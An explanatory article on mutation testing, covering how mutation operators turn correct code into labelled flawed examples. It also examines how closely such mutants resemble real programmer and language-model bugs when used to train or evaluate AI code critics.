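# Mutation testing operators as a source of flawed code for training and testing AI code critics

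## What is a mutant, and why would a code critic be trained on one?

Mutation testing measures how good a program's tests are. A tool makes one small change to a working program, such as replacing a plus with a minus, and runs the program's tests on the changed version. If a test now fails, the tests can detect that mistake. If they all still pass, they have a gap, and the programmer can see where it is. Over many such changes, the share that the tests detect is the grade for the whole collection of tests, or test suite.

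Mutation testing makes small changes to a program to check its tests. The changed programs, called mutants, now have a second use. Each contains a fault whose line is recorded, and people who build AI models for reviewing code need many such examples. These models, called code critics, read code together with a description of the task and report whether the code is wrong, and usually where and why. The use of mutants to check tests has been studied since the 1970s, but it is much less clear how many of the results hold for a critic, which may never run the code.

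### Grading the tests

*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) uses a one-line Python function that computes a term of an arithmetic progression, a sequence that grows by a constant step. The function takes the first term a, the position n and the step d, and returns a + (n − 1) × d. Changing the 1 to a 2 makes it return a + (n − 2) × d, which is wrong. The changed program is a mutant. The fixed rule behind the change, here replacing one constant with another, is a mutation operator.

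A test kills a mutant when the mutant's result differs from the original program's. For the fifth term of the sequence that starts at 1 and rises by 2, the original returns 9 and the mutant returns 7, so a test with those numbers kills the mutant. The two outputs always differ by the step, d, so every test with a nonzero step kills the mutant. A test with a step of 0 does not, because all terms of a constant sequence are the same and an error in the position makes no difference. If a programmer had tested only constant sequences, the mutant would survive, meaning that no test in the suite kills it, and the programmer would know to add a test with a nonzero step.

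Testing also needs an oracle, which is whatever decides if a program's output is right. In an automated test, the oracle is usually a line containing the expected value, here 9. A second program known to be correct can also serve as the oracle, and so can a person. *A Theoretical Framework for Understanding Mutation-Based Testing Methods* (2016) treats the human oracle as the practical substitute for a correct program that nobody has in executable form.

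Offutt and Untch (2000), in *Mutation 2000*, set out the traditional procedure. The tool creates the mutants. The tester supplies test inputs, runs each on the original program and checks the output. A wrong output means that the tester has found an actual bug and must fix it before going on. If the output is right, the tool runs the same input on every mutant still alive and marks as dead those that give a different result. At the end it computes the mutation score:

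mutation score = killed mutants ÷ (all mutants − equivalent mutants)

The subtraction excludes mutants that behave exactly like the original, since no test could kill them. The tester then writes new tests for the surviving mutants and repeats the cycle until the score is high enough.

*Fault-Based Testing* (2007), a textbook chapter, gives the example of a program that converts line endings between Unix, DOS and Macintosh text files. A suite of seven tests kills one of four mutants, a score of 25 percent. One of the three survivors is equivalent to the original program. It changes a check that a counter is at or above a limit into a check that the counter equals the limit, and since the counter rises one step at a time, both checks become true at the same moment. Excluding that mutant raises the score to one out of three, or 33 percent.

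An eighth test, a file that mixes DOS and Unix line endings, kills one of the two remaining mutants. It should have killed the other as well, but the original program had a bug and failed on the file in the same way as that mutant. The program had been in regular use and was thought to be correct until it became a textbook example. Comparing its output with the expected output would have revealed the bug, which could not be found by comparing it with the mutant's. The same problem affects anyone who uses mutants as examples of faulty code, since a mutant counts as wrong only if the original is assumed to be right.

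Richard Lipton proposed mutation testing in 1971 in a term paper for a class, as Offutt and Untch recount, but researchers generally cite DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward's *Hints on Test Data Selection* (1978) as the founding publication. It advised working programmers to save effort by concentrating on simple errors, because tests that uncover those often uncover much more complex ones too. Cummings (2019), in *Development and Analysis of Mutation Testing*, credits the 1978 paper with the first full mutation testing system, which was for programs in Fortran. Jia and Harman (2011), in *An Analysis and Survey of the Development of Mutation Testing*, collected more than 390 papers on the subject from 1977 to 2009. Industry was slower to take an interest, partly because every mutant requires another run of the tests.

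Mutants are still used for their original purpose, now sometimes with language models writing the tests. In *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026), one model writes a test suite, then a second model receives the surviving mutants by name and writes tests to kill them. The loop repeats until no more mutants die. A test either kills a mutant or does not, so no model has to judge another model's work.

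### What a critic reads and what it reports

A code critic judges code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a critic trained at OpenAI. It takes a question and an answer that contains code, and writes comments, each attached to a passage it quotes from the answer. In an example from OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), the task was to write a function that opens a file only if the file is inside a directory named "/safedir". The code checked whether the file's path began with those characters. CriticGPT quoted that line, objected that a user could get around the check with a similarly named directory, and recommended a library function that compares paths properly.

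Bottman and Oblomkov require a stricter kind of answer. Their critics answer either CORRECT, or BUGGY with a counterexample, which is an input on which the program gives a wrong result. A checking program runs that input on a reference solution and on the code under review, and accepts the counterexample if the reviewed code returns something different, crashes or runs out of time. A computer can therefore check a counterexample instantly, while a person has to read a prose comment to judge whether it is right. The verdict CORRECT comes with no comparable evidence, because passing tests does not prove a program right. On the progression mutant above, the most likely response from a small model already trained on buggy programs was CORRECT, but three of eight responses drawn at random from the same model contained a valid counterexample.

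A critic can fail in two ways. It can accept faulty code, which is a missed bug, or reject correct code, which is a false alarm. How much each costs depends on the job. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, put the value of a reviewer's comment to a programmer as follows:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

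Programmers ignore a reviewer that is often wrong, so OpenAI accepted some missed bugs in its deployed reviewer to reduce false alarms. When a critic is used to train a code-writing model, missed bugs matter more than false alarms, so an over-sensitive critic is tolerable. In both cases, counting the bugs found is not enough to judge a critic, because one that rejected every program would find them all. Test sets therefore also need correct programs, which make up half of Bottman and Oblomkov's data.

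### More code than people can check

Critics are in demand because AI models now write so much code. *What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026) reports that at Meta the number of code changes per developer per month rose by 51 percent in a year and the number of significant lines in each human-submitted change by 106 percent, while the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in which 45 percent named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, and 47 percent said their organizations rely on AI agents to review code that those agents wrote. A vendor of AI code review sponsored the survey, so the figures may be biased in its favor, but OpenAI also uses AI to review code on a large scale. Its automated reviewer checks every proposed change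 inside the company and, as of October 2025, was handling more than 100,000 outside changes a day.

Using an AI critic does not by itself eliminate the code review backlog. Murphy-Hill (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed 2,590 people at a large software company and found no correlation between using AI for review and having less trouble keeping up with the volume. The finding cannot show what would have happened without the AI reviewers, but it suggests that the quality of critics matters, and therefore the quality of their training data does too.

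McAleese and colleagues also built a critic to improve the human feedback used to train chatbots. Part of that training is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. This works only if people can tell a good answer from a bad one. As the mistakes in model-written code get subtler, the raters need help, and a critic can point out what they would otherwise miss.

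### Why the flaw has to be known

Training a critic raises the same difficulty, since someone or something must judge its critiques. Ordinary model-written code is poorly suited to this. McAleese and colleagues explain that many answers contain no severe bug, which leaves the critic little to find. When there is one, a human rater may be unable to confirm an obscure complaint or may fail to notice a serious problem that the critique left out, and style sways the rater's preferences. Expert critiques also take a long time to write. The study's contractors spent a median of around fifty minutes on each one.

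A known bug removes much of the guesswork from rating a critique, because the rater only has to check whether the critique mentions it. Such bugs are called inserted bugs, which a rule, a person or a model puts into working code on purpose, as opposed to real faults, which a person or a model introduces by accident. CriticGPT was trained mostly on bugs that people inserted by hand. A mutation operator inserts them automatically, at almost no cost, and the mutant comes with every label except a written explanation: the tool records the changed line, the original program is the repair, and any test that kills the mutant supplies a counterexample.

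### Tests run the code, a critic reads it

Nobody designed mutants for training or testing code critics. Offutt and Untch state that mutation analysis measures the quality of the tests, and that testing the software is, strictly speaking, a side effect. The test suite runs each mutant and compares its output with the original program's. In the basic case, a critic has one program and no original to compare it with. It must work out what the code should do from the task description, and what it does from reading the code. It can also reach the right verdict for a bad reason, such as the altered line looking odd.

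A mutant can therefore be good for evaluating a test suite but bad for training a critic. Some mutation operators imitate mistakes that a programmer might make. Others, as Offutt and Untch describe, are meant to force testers into good habits, such as executing every branch or making every expression equal zero at least once. A mutant of the second kind is useful for evaluating tests even if no programmer would ever write it, but it may mislead a critic about what faulty code looks like.

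The competent programmer hypothesis assumes that programmers write code that is correct or only slightly different from correct code. *A new perspective on the competent programmer hypothesis* (2021) quotes the founding paper's wording, that programmers "create programs that are close to being correct". In *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*, Budd, DeMillo and colleagues (1980) stated this more formally as the assumption that either the program P computes the intended function or some program Q close to P does. This allows testers to look only at small changes. To justify the same approach for a critic, the assumption would have to hold for the code the critic will review, much of which now comes from AI models. OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement of CriticGPT that real mistakes can be spread over many parts of an answer, while its own work had concentrated on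 errors that a reviewer can point to in one place, which is the only kind a mutant with a single change contains.

The coupling effect is the claim that tests which detect simple faults will also detect most complex ones. Researchers usually study it by comparing first-order mutants, which contain one change, with higher-order mutants, which combine two or more. *Fault-Based Testing* argues that a complex change amounts to several small ones, so a test that exposes a small change may also expose the combination, as long as one change does not mask the effect of another. This argument is about running programs. For a critic that only reads code, the coupling effect would have to mean that practice on one-change flaws makes a model better at spotting complex ones, which the argument about masking gives no reason to expect.

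An equivalent mutant behaves like the original on every allowed input, so it is not a bug. Jia and Harman note that no tool can identify all equivalent mutants, because no general procedure exists for deciding whether two programs are equivalent. These mutants mainly waste a tester's time, but in a critic's data they are correct programs labeled "buggy". Training on them teaches the critic to raise false alarms, and an evaluation that includes them counts a missed bug when the critic rightly accepts one. Bottman and Oblomkov avoid this by keeping only mutants that fail a hidden test. However, this filter also discards real bugs that the tests are too weak to catch, which are bugs a critic would be especially useful for finding.

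## How does a rule turn correct code into a labelled flawed example?

This Python function returns the largest number in a list:

```python
def largest(xs):
    best = xs[0]
    for x in xs[1:]:
        if x > best:
            best = x
    return best
```

The variable `best` starts as the first element, `xs[0]`. Python counts positions from 0, so `xs[1:]` is the list without its first element. The loop goes through those elements and updates `best` whenever it finds a larger number. A tool needs only the code, some tests and a set of mutation operators to produce flawed versions of this function.

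### From source code to mutant

The tool first parses the program's text into an abstract syntax tree. Each node is one construct, such as a loop, a comparison or a constant, with its parts below it. The comparison `x > best` is a node with two variables and an operator. Editing the text directly would be less reliable, because a search for ">" would also find that character in comments and in messages to the user. Mutation operators are also simpler to write for trees, as *A new perspective on the competent programmer hypothesis* points out.

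Next, the tool finds the places where each operator applies. *Lightweight Lexical Test Prioritization for Immediate Feedback* (2020), which describes a tool for planting faults in Python code, defines an operator as a pair of rules. One determines which nodes the operator applies to, and the other generates the replacement for each node. The choice of nodes can reflect how people use the language. For example, this tool's arithmetic operator ignores the % sign because Python programmers mostly use it to insert values into text and seldom to compute remainders.

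*Hybrid Fault-Driven Mutation Testing for Python* (Alimadadi and Gharachorlu, 2026) describes PyTation, a tool that lists all the possible changes before making any. Each entry gives the operator, the exact location in the code and whatever else the change requires, such as the names of an object's other attributes. For each entry, PyTation edits the node, converts the tree back into source code, runs the project's tests and records which failed. It then restores the original program, so every mutant contains exactly one change.

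The conversion back into source code can leave traces. PyTation uses Python's standard syntax-tree module, which discards comments and the original layout. This doesn't affect a test suite, but a critic might learn to recognize mutants by their missing comments. The correct programs in the training data should therefore go through the same conversion.

In a compiled language such as Java, the mutant must also compile, which limits the flaws a tool can make. Deleting the line that declares a variable breaks every later line that uses it. Google's deletion operator therefore skips declarations, according to *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (2021), a study of mutation testing at the company. It also skips `return`, `break` and `continue` statements, because removing them often prevents compilation or creates an endless loop. *The Inversive Relationship Between Bugs and Patches*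 (2023) reports that the Java tools PIT and Major avoid compilation failures by not deleting statements.

Finally, someone collecting data for a critic runs the tests and keeps the killed mutants, unlike a tester, who studies the survivors. A failing test proves that the change broke something. This filter can discard most of the mutants. In *SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025), a system that plants bugs in open-source projects to train coding agents, only 40.2 percent of rule-based changes to the syntax tree broke a test.

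### Six mutants of one function

The table shows six mutants of `largest` and what each returns on three tests. The correct answers are 3, 2 and 2.

| Change | [1, 2, 3] | [2, 1] | [1, 2] | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `x > best` becomes `x < best` | 1 | 1 | 1 | killed |
| `x > best` becomes `x >= best` | 3 | 2 | 2 | survives |
| `xs[1:]` becomes `xs[2:]` | 3 | 2 | 1 | killed |
| `xs[0]` becomes `xs[1]` | 3 | 1 | 2 | killed |
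| the update `best = x` is deleted | 1 | 2 | 1 | killed |
| `xs[1:]` becomes `xs[0:]` | 3 | 2 | 2 | survives |

The tests kill four mutants. The two that survive are equivalent to the original, because `>=` only makes the function sometimes replace `best` with an equal number, and `xs[0:]` only makes it compare the first element with itself. Equivalent mutants are not counted, so the mutation score is four out of four.

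The tests strongly affect which mutants enter a critic's data. The list [1, 2, 3] kills only two mutants, though it looks the most thorough of the three, and the other two lists kill those mutants as well. Only [1, 2] kills the `xs[2:]` mutant, which skips the second element. Without that test, a data builder who kept only killed mutants would discard a real bug.

### The main families of operators

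*On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro, Abdulsattar et al., 2026) uses 20 operators to create pairs of correct and faulty programs for studying how language models represent correctness internally. These operators cover most of the changes that general-purpose mutation tools make.

| Family | Operator | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic and comparison | Replace arithmetic operator | `a + b` | `a - b` |
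| | Delete arithmetic operator | `a + b` | `a` |
| | Insert arithmetic operator | `a` | `a + 1` |
| | Replace comparison | `a == b` | `a != b` |
| | Replace bitwise operator | bitwise "or" | bitwise "and" |
| | Negate a value | `x` | `-x` |
| Variables and constants | Replace constant | `x = 5` | `x = 6` |
| | Variable to constant | `return x` | `return 0` |
| | Constant to variable | `return 0` | `return x` |
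| | Variable to another variable | `a = b` | `a = c` |
| | New object to nothing | `Node()` | `None` |
| Control flow and logic | Delete statement | `x = 1; y = 2` | `y = 2` |
| | Replace logical operator | `a and b` | `a or b` |
| | Delete logical operator | `a and b` | `a` |
| | Insert "not" | `if x:` | `if not x:` |
| | Delete "not" | `not x` | `x` |
| | Remove a condition | `if a:` | `if True:` |
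| | Return nothing | `return x` | `return None` |
| | Return true | `return x` | `return True` |
| | Return false | `return x` | `return False` |

Three of these operators account for all six mutants of `largest`: replacing a comparison, replacing a constant and deleting a statement.

A single operator can produce several mutants in one place. *Practical Mutation Testing at Scale* (Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues, 2021) lists five operators that Google uses across ten programming languages. The one that changes comparisons can turn `a > b` into `a < b`, `a <= b`, `a >= b`, true or false. Google dropped another traditional operator, which takes the absolute value of an expression, because in Google's code it mostly acted on times and counts, which are never negative anyway.

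Some operators also apply in far more places than others. Deletion produced 68 percent of Google's nearly 17 million mutants. In Ribeiro and colleagues' data, deletion was the most common operator on BigCodeBench, a set of tasks that use external code libraries, at about 31 percent. On HumanEval, a set of short self-contained problems, the most common operator was replacing constants, at about 27 percent. Training a critic on all the mutants a tool produces will therefore expose it to some kinds of flaw much more often than others, regardless of how often programmers make them.

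General operators also omit some familiar mistakes. *The Inversive Relationship Between Bugs and Patches* looked at real Java faults that automatic repair tools could match but PIT and Major could not. These included two swapped arguments, a missing argument and a call to a similar but incorrect method. *Tailored Mutants Fit Bugs Better* (2016) proposes replacing variable and field names with other plausible ones, which captures many real defects but greatly increases the number of mutants.

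PyTation's seven operators come from a study of bug fixes in 1,000 Python projects, and each reverses a common fix to recreate the bug. One of those bugs was in the code for OpenAI's GPT-2 language model. The program opened a file without specifying its character encoding and crashed on Windows, where the default encoding is different. The fix added an encoding argument, so one PyTation operator removes optional arguments.

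Operators can be narrower still. *TEA-Bench-BR* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents turn clinical rules into software, uses hand-written operators for errors typical of that work. They make the program treat every month as 30 days long, skip the reverse scoring that some questionnaire items need, or use > where a cut-off requires ≥. The resulting bugs are closer to mistakes that a programmer in the field might make, but someone who knows the field has to write the operators.

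### Why tools check types

Python does not check types before it runs a program. The plus sign adds numbers and joins pieces of text, but the minus sign does not work on text. If a tool changes plus to minus between two pieces of text, the program stops with a type error whenever it reaches that line. The tests fail, and the mutant enters the data as a bug.

A critic could spot this flaw without reading the task description, since subtracting text is wrong whatever the program is for. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore infer the types first and block arithmetic changes on text and lists. They note that running the tests cannot separate trivial crashes from subtle logical errors, because both make tests fail. *Tailored Mutants Fit Bugs Better* applies a similar restriction to names, replacing a variable only with one of a compatible type.

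Some mutants that crash are still worth keeping, because real Python bugs often crash too. Alimadadi and Gharachorlu describe a bug in Home Assistant, a home automation program, where the code tried to send event data to a database without first converting it to an ordinary dictionary. The line looked reasonable, and a reviewer needed to know the data's type to see the problem. PyTation imitates such bugs by deleting conversions, except where the value already has the right type and the deletion would change nothing. The `xs[1]` mutant of `largest`, which crashes on a list with one element, is also worth keeping because finding that failure requires thinking about short lists.

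### How many mutants a program yields

Even short programs have many places where a rule can change the code. The counts below are not directly comparable because some include only killed mutants and the tools use different operators.

| Source | Unit | Number of mutants |
|---|---|---|
| *TEA-Bench-BR* | one clinical task | 6 to 21 |
| Bottman and Oblomkov | one basic Python problem | about 10, killed only |
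| Ribeiro and colleagues | one BigCodeBench task | about 25, killed only |
| Ribeiro and colleagues | one HumanEval task | about 32, killed only |
| *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* | one Python module | 69 to 255 |
| Alimadadi and Gharachorlu | one open-source project | 309 on average |
| Petrović and colleagues | one code change at Google | median of 820 |

PyTation's average is low for whole projects because its seven operators are specialized and it changes only code that the tests run. Google reduces the number of mutants before showing any to programmers. Allowing only one mutant per line lowers the median from 820 to 77, and then skipping code that programmers rarely test, such as logging statements, lowers it further to 7.

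A critic's data is less varied than the number of mutants suggests. Bottman and Oblomkov obtained 7,358 bugs from 726 problems. Their training set for reinforcement learning has 11,076 prompts but covers only 545 problems, and it repeats each correct program to match its number of mutants. Their test set has at most two mutants per problem, which prevents a program with many places to change from dominating the score.

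### Combining changes

All these counts are of first-order mutants. *A new perspective on the competent programmer hypothesis* defines a higher-order mutant as the result of a chain of operators m₁ to mₖ, each applied to the tree that the previous one produced:

faulty tree = mₖ(… m₂(m₁(correct tree)))

A mutant's order, k, is the number of changes made to the original code. Changing a plus to a minus and then replacing the variable `a` with `b` gives a second-order mutant.

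Two changes can hide each other's effects. Suppose a tool changes both `xs[0]` to `xs[1]` and `xs[1:]` to `xs[0:]` in `largest`. The first change alone makes the test [2, 1] fail, and the second alone is harmless. With both changes, `best` starts as the second element but the loop covers the entire list, so the function is correct for every list of two or more numbers and passes all three tests. On the list [5], however, the original returns 5, while the mutant crashes because there is no second element.

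Trying every combination is rarely practical. The 820 mutants of a typical Google code change could form up to 335,790 pairs. Yang and colleagues limit the search by merging only bugs that have already broken a test, and only within the same file or part of a project. Of the merged versions, 96.9 percent also broke a test.

### What the record contains

Tools usually save a record for each mutant. *MutantResult*, the documentation of one such format, lists an identifier, the operator's name, the replacement code, the start and end of the changed code, the tests that ran it and the tests that killed it. For the `xs[2:]` mutant of `largest`, the record would include the location in the third line, the constant-replacement operator and the test [1, 2].

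This, together with the original program, gives a critic's trainer the location of the bug, the kind of change, the repair and a counterexample without extra work. In this example, the counterexample is `largest([1, 2])`, which should return 2 but returns 1.

Extracting the counterexample from a failing test sometimes takes more work, because the test may do more than call one function with simple values. Bottman and Oblomkov found a usable call in a failing test for 514 of their 545 training problems. Many tools stop at the first failing test to save time, so the record may contain only one of several tests that would have killed the mutant.

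The missing explanation is harder to supply. The record shows that a 1 became a 2, but a useful review comment would explain that the loop skips the second element and so misses the largest number when it is in that position. To train a critic to write such comments, someone must write examples or have a model generate them, and then check that they are right.

The record also doesn't show how serious the bug is. On a list of ten different numbers in random order, the `xs[2:]` mutant is wrong one time in ten, while the mutant that never updates `best` is wrong nine times in ten. Both are recorded as "killed". A trainer could estimate failure rates by running the mutants on more inputs, but the harm from each failure would still depend on what the program is for.

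The record also lacks the reason for the mistake. A programmer might write `xs[1]` for the first element out of habit from a language that counts from 1, whereas the operator produces the same code because there was a constant 0 to change. A critic therefore can't learn from the record alone where programmers tend to go wrong, unless the operator was based on a known mistake, as in PyTation and *TEA-Bench-BR*.

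### What fixed rules cannot produce

A general-purpose operator changes code without using the task description, so it cannot target mistakes that come from misreading a requirement. Suppose the task had asked for the number furthest from zero. A programmer who overlooked this might write `largest` as it appears above. The correct version would compare `abs(x)` with `abs(best)`, where `abs` removes the minus sign, so a tool would have to delete both calls to `abs` to recreate the mistake.

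Occasionally, a single change to correct code can reproduce a misreading of the task. Ribeiro and colleagues give an example from HumanEval, where the task is to add up the odd numbers at even positions in a list, and a language model used the odd positions instead. The correct solution tests whether dividing a position by 2 leaves a remainder of 0. Replacing that 0 with a 1 gives a program with the same fault, although the model's code also differed from the correct solution in other ways.

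Deleting code can imitate a missing feature if the feature is all in one place. If `largest` began with a check for empty lists, removing the check would make it look as if the programmer had forgotten about empty lists. If a feature were spread over several functions, imitating its absence would require several coordinated deletions. A wrong choice of algorithm is even harder to imitate, since the whole structure of the program may be different. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) warns that standard operators may produce too many simple arithmetic and logical bugs and too few involving algorithms or data structures.

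The Google study gives some idea of how much could be gained from better operators. The researchers examined 50 real bugs for which the company's operators had produced no mutant that the tests exposing the bug would also have exposed. In 14 cases, a stronger version of an existing operator might have worked. In 13, Google had left out a suitable operator, partly to keep the number of mutants manageable. For the other 23, the researchers could think of no suitable operator. Some of these bugs were subtle configuration changes, and others were errors in a specification or protocol. The researchers concluded that mutation testing helps to check whether programmers have implemented an algorithm correctly, but not whether they chose the correct algorithm.

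*LoLBench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents working on large software systems, gets around this limit by changing the requirements first. Its builders alter one section of a written proposal, ask language models to revise the correct solution to match, and check that the new program behaves differently. Model judges and human experts select which versions to keep. The process produced 1,688 mutants. It takes far more work than applying a fixed rule, but the altered section also shows which requirement the program violates, and a trainer could base an explanation on it.

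## Do real mistakes look like mutants?

The competent programmer hypothesis holds that programmers write code that is close to correct. DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward introduced it in 1978 and called this closeness "one great advantage that is almost never exploited". They offered no proof, and *A new perspective on the competent programmer hypothesis* describes the later evidence as inconclusive. Much of the disagreement arises because researchers define "close" differently.

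### Close in text or close in behavior

A faulty program can be close to a correct one in its text, where a small edit would repair it, or in its behavior, where it gives wrong results on only a few inputs. Offutt and Hayes (1995) examined this difference between the syntax and the semantics of faults.

The two kinds of closeness often come apart. In the function `largest`, changing `x > best` to `x < best` alters one character, but the function then returns the smallest number in the list instead of the largest. It is wrong on every list whose numbers are not all equal. Another programmer might skip the loop and write this:

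```python
def largest(xs):
    return max([0] + xs)
```

This version shares almost no text with the original, yet it is wrong only on lists of negative numbers.

`max([0] + xs)` is also one small edit away from a correct program, `max(xs)`. This satisfies the hypothesis, which requires only that some correct program is nearby. But a mutation tool starts from one particular correct program and produces only the faults around it. No standard operator would turn the loop into `max([0] + xs)`.

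### What a tester needs and what a critic needs

Budd and colleagues showed in 1980 how the hypothesis lets a tester conclude that a program is correct. Let P be the program under test and Φ the set of programs close to it. The tester looks for inputs that P handles correctly and that distinguish P from every program in Φ not equivalent to it. If the hypothesis holds, either P is correct or some program in Φ is. A correct program in Φ would agree with P on all the tester's inputs, because P is right on them. Only programs equivalent to P do that, so P must be correct too.

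This argument works for any definition of "close", as long as Φ contains a correct program. Gopinath, Jensen and Groce (2014), in *Mutations*, point out that the first version of a large program is not close to correct as a whole. Mutation testing needs only the weaker assumption that each fault, taken alone, is close to its repair. Testers may not need even that, because if tests that kill mutants also catch real faults in practice, it does not matter whether the two look alike.

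A critic that reads code without running it learns from the text of its examples, so it also matters what the flawed code looks like, how much of the program is wrong and how often each kind of flaw occurs. This is an inference from how such critics work, not an experimental result, and it would apply less to a critic that had learned to trace a program's execution step by step.

The direction of the change matters too. A tester mutates a program that somebody wrote, which is close to a correct version according to the hypothesis. Someone building data for a critic starts with a correct program and has to turn it into one with a mistake that people make. A tool can easily delete a necessary line, but it can't easily invent the unnecessary line that a confused programmer would add.

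### How large real fixes are

The first researchers to compare mutants with real faults examined 296 errors in TeX, a typesetting program. They found that 21 percent were simple errors involving a single token, the smallest meaningful unit of code, such as a name, number or operator. Gopinath and colleagues extended the comparison to more than 5,000 open-source projects in C, Java, Python and Haskell.

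They trained a classifier to separate bug fixes from other changes in the projects' revision histories. They then removed comments and differences in layout, and compared successive versions token by token. A bug fix can contain several separate changes, and for each one they averaged the number of tokens removed and the number added, so replacing one name with another counts as one token. Finally, they sorted the changes into classes of mutation operator, with leftover classes for those that fit none.

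| | C | Java | Python | Haskell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens per change in bug fixes | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Changes of at most one token | 30% | 24% | 19% | 35% |
| Changes that fit an operator class | 38% | 38% | 38% | 13% |
| Changes that swap one variable for another | 30% | 32% | 25% | 10% |
| Bug fixes consisting of a single change | 24% | 31% | 48% | 53% |
| Bug fixes that one operator could account for | 9% | 11% | 16% | 11% |

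The last row is an estimate, calculated by multiplying the share of bug fixes that consist of a single change by the share of those changes that fit an operator class. By this estimate, a first-order mutant could have reproduced roughly one real bug in ten, or one in six in Python.

Most of the matches come from one mutation operator, which swaps one variable for another. The textbook mutation, which replaces one operator symbol, such as a plus, with another, accounts for at most 0.06 percent of the changes in bug fixes and at most 0.65 percent of fixes that consist of a single change. Training a critic mainly on such mutants would teach it to find a mistake that programmers hardly ever leave for a later fix.

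The classifier behind these figures agreed with human labels only 79 percent of the time. *A new perspective on the competent programmer hypothesis* adds that developers often mix unrelated edits into a bug fix, which makes faults look larger than they are, and that a single mutation can change several tokens. Mislabeling is unlikely to explain the result, though, because the average bug fix was larger in the patches that Gopinath and colleagues classified by hand, at about 7 tokens in C and Java and nearly 11 in Python and Haskell. Unrelated edits could still cause errors in both samples.

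### Rebuilding real bugs from mutations

*A new perspective on the competent programmer hypothesis* also treats expecting a single mutation to reproduce a bug as too strict. It allows chains of mutations of any length and searches for a chain that would turn the repaired code back into the faulty code.

They used 397 bugs from five projects in Defects4J, a collection of real Java bugs with verified fixes. The fixes changed 471 files. For each file, the search started from the syntax tree of the repaired version and applied mutations one at a time. Trying every chain of mutations would have taken far too long, so the search always continued from the most promising one. It scored each chain by adding the number of mutations so far to an estimate of the edits still needed to reach the faulty version.

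With the eleven default operators of the Java tool PIT, the search fully reproduced 14 of the 471 file changes, or 3 percent, each with a single mutation. In 320 cases, the operators could not bring the code any closer to the faulty version. The researchers then added five more flexible operators, including one that replaces any name with another valid name and one that deletes any method call. Full reproductions rose to 27, or 6 percent, with chains of up to four mutations, and cases without any progress fell to 97.

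About four-fifths of the mutations in these chains deleted a method call. The search mostly failed where the faulty code contained something the repaired code did not, such as an extra call or a different conditional block. An operator that inserted calls would have to choose a suitable one from all those available and put it in a sensible place. The researchers doubted that anyone could write a general rule for this, and suggested learning such changes from a project's past bugs instead.

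They nevertheless concluded that the competent programmer hypothesis seems to be true. Most partial chains covered between 50 and 70 percent of the necessary changes, so the researchers doubled each chain's length to estimate the length of a complete one. On that estimate, four or fewer mutations would reproduce 40 percent of the bugs, ten or fewer 60 percent, and twenty or fewer 80 percent. They saw this as evidence that most bugs are small and that the operators are not expressive enough to produce them. They acknowledged that their results would count strongly against the hypothesis if it required single mutations.

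The estimate leaves out the bugs on which the search made no progress, and it assumes suitable operators that do not yet exist. People could also disagree about whether ten mutations is still a small difference. For someone collecting data for a critic, the measured success rate matters more than the estimate, whatever the reason for the failures. Existing operators reproduced between 3 and 6 percent of the changes.

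Operators made for one field can match real faults better. *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (2024) reports that DeepCrime, a mutation tool for neural-network programs, could fully reproduce 20 percent of the faults in several collections. Leaving out two collections that the tool was not designed to handle raises the figure to 43 percent.

### Equally easy to detect

Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005), in *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?*, concluded that mutants are similar to real faults. Their main evidence came from Space, a C program of 5,905 lines developed at the European Space Agency, with 38 recorded real faults. They made mutants by changing constants, replacing operators, negating conditions and deleting statements. They drew 5,000 random test suites of 100 tests each and measured the share of mutants and of real faults that each suite detected.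 The median share was 75 percent for mutants and 76 percent for real faults.

The study also covered seven smaller programs with faults that people had inserted by hand. In these programs, the mutants were easier to detect than the inserted faults. On one program, the median suite caught 93 percent of the mutants but only 68 percent of the inserted faults. The inserted faults were probably not typical, because the people who assembled them had thrown out many that tests caught too easily. So faults that people invent are not necessarily more realistic than mutants.

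The result for Space is compatible with the findings about tokens and chains of mutations, because Andrews and colleagues compared how easily tests detect faults, and a test can fail whether one token is wrong or forty lines are. Detection rates are also a coarse measure of behavior, since two sets of faults can have the same average rate even if different tests catch them. Andrews and colleagues saw their result as support for the competent programmer hypothesis, but they restated the hypothesis as the assumption that tests which kill mutants will detect programmers' faults. That version concerns only what tests can detect, so it could be true even if mutants looked nothing like real mistakes, and it would then be of little help to a critic that only reads code.

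### When a language model writes the code

Budd and colleagues limited the hypothesis to programmers who are competent and understand the task well. A language model may not meet this condition. It can misread a task and still write fluent code, and the hypothesis gives no reason to expect such a program to be close to a correct one. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) lists misunderstood intent as a source of logic bugs, while syntax is easier for models to learn.

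Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Characteristics of Code Generation Errors*, examined 557 wrong solutions that six models from 2022 and 2023 wrote for the HumanEval problems. They debugged each solution by hand and followed the model's own approach where it differed from the reference, so that an unusual but sensible method would not count as an error. Even so, 84 percent of the wrong solutions were more than 50 edits from a correct version. More than 40 percent of the errors were whole blocks of wrong or missing code. The most common causes were incorrect conditions and code that departed from the logic of the task. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed less often than the smaller models, but their failures tended to be further from correct code.

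Some of the errors did look like mutants. One task was to count sentences that start with the word "I", but GPT-4's code counted every sentence that starts with the letter "I". Adding a space after the "I" in the code fixes the bug, and a mutation operator that replaces constants could reintroduce it.

These models are old, and current ones make different mistakes. *PROBE* (2026), a code generation benchmark, reports that models still make basic errors and often miss edge cases or constraints specific to the problem.

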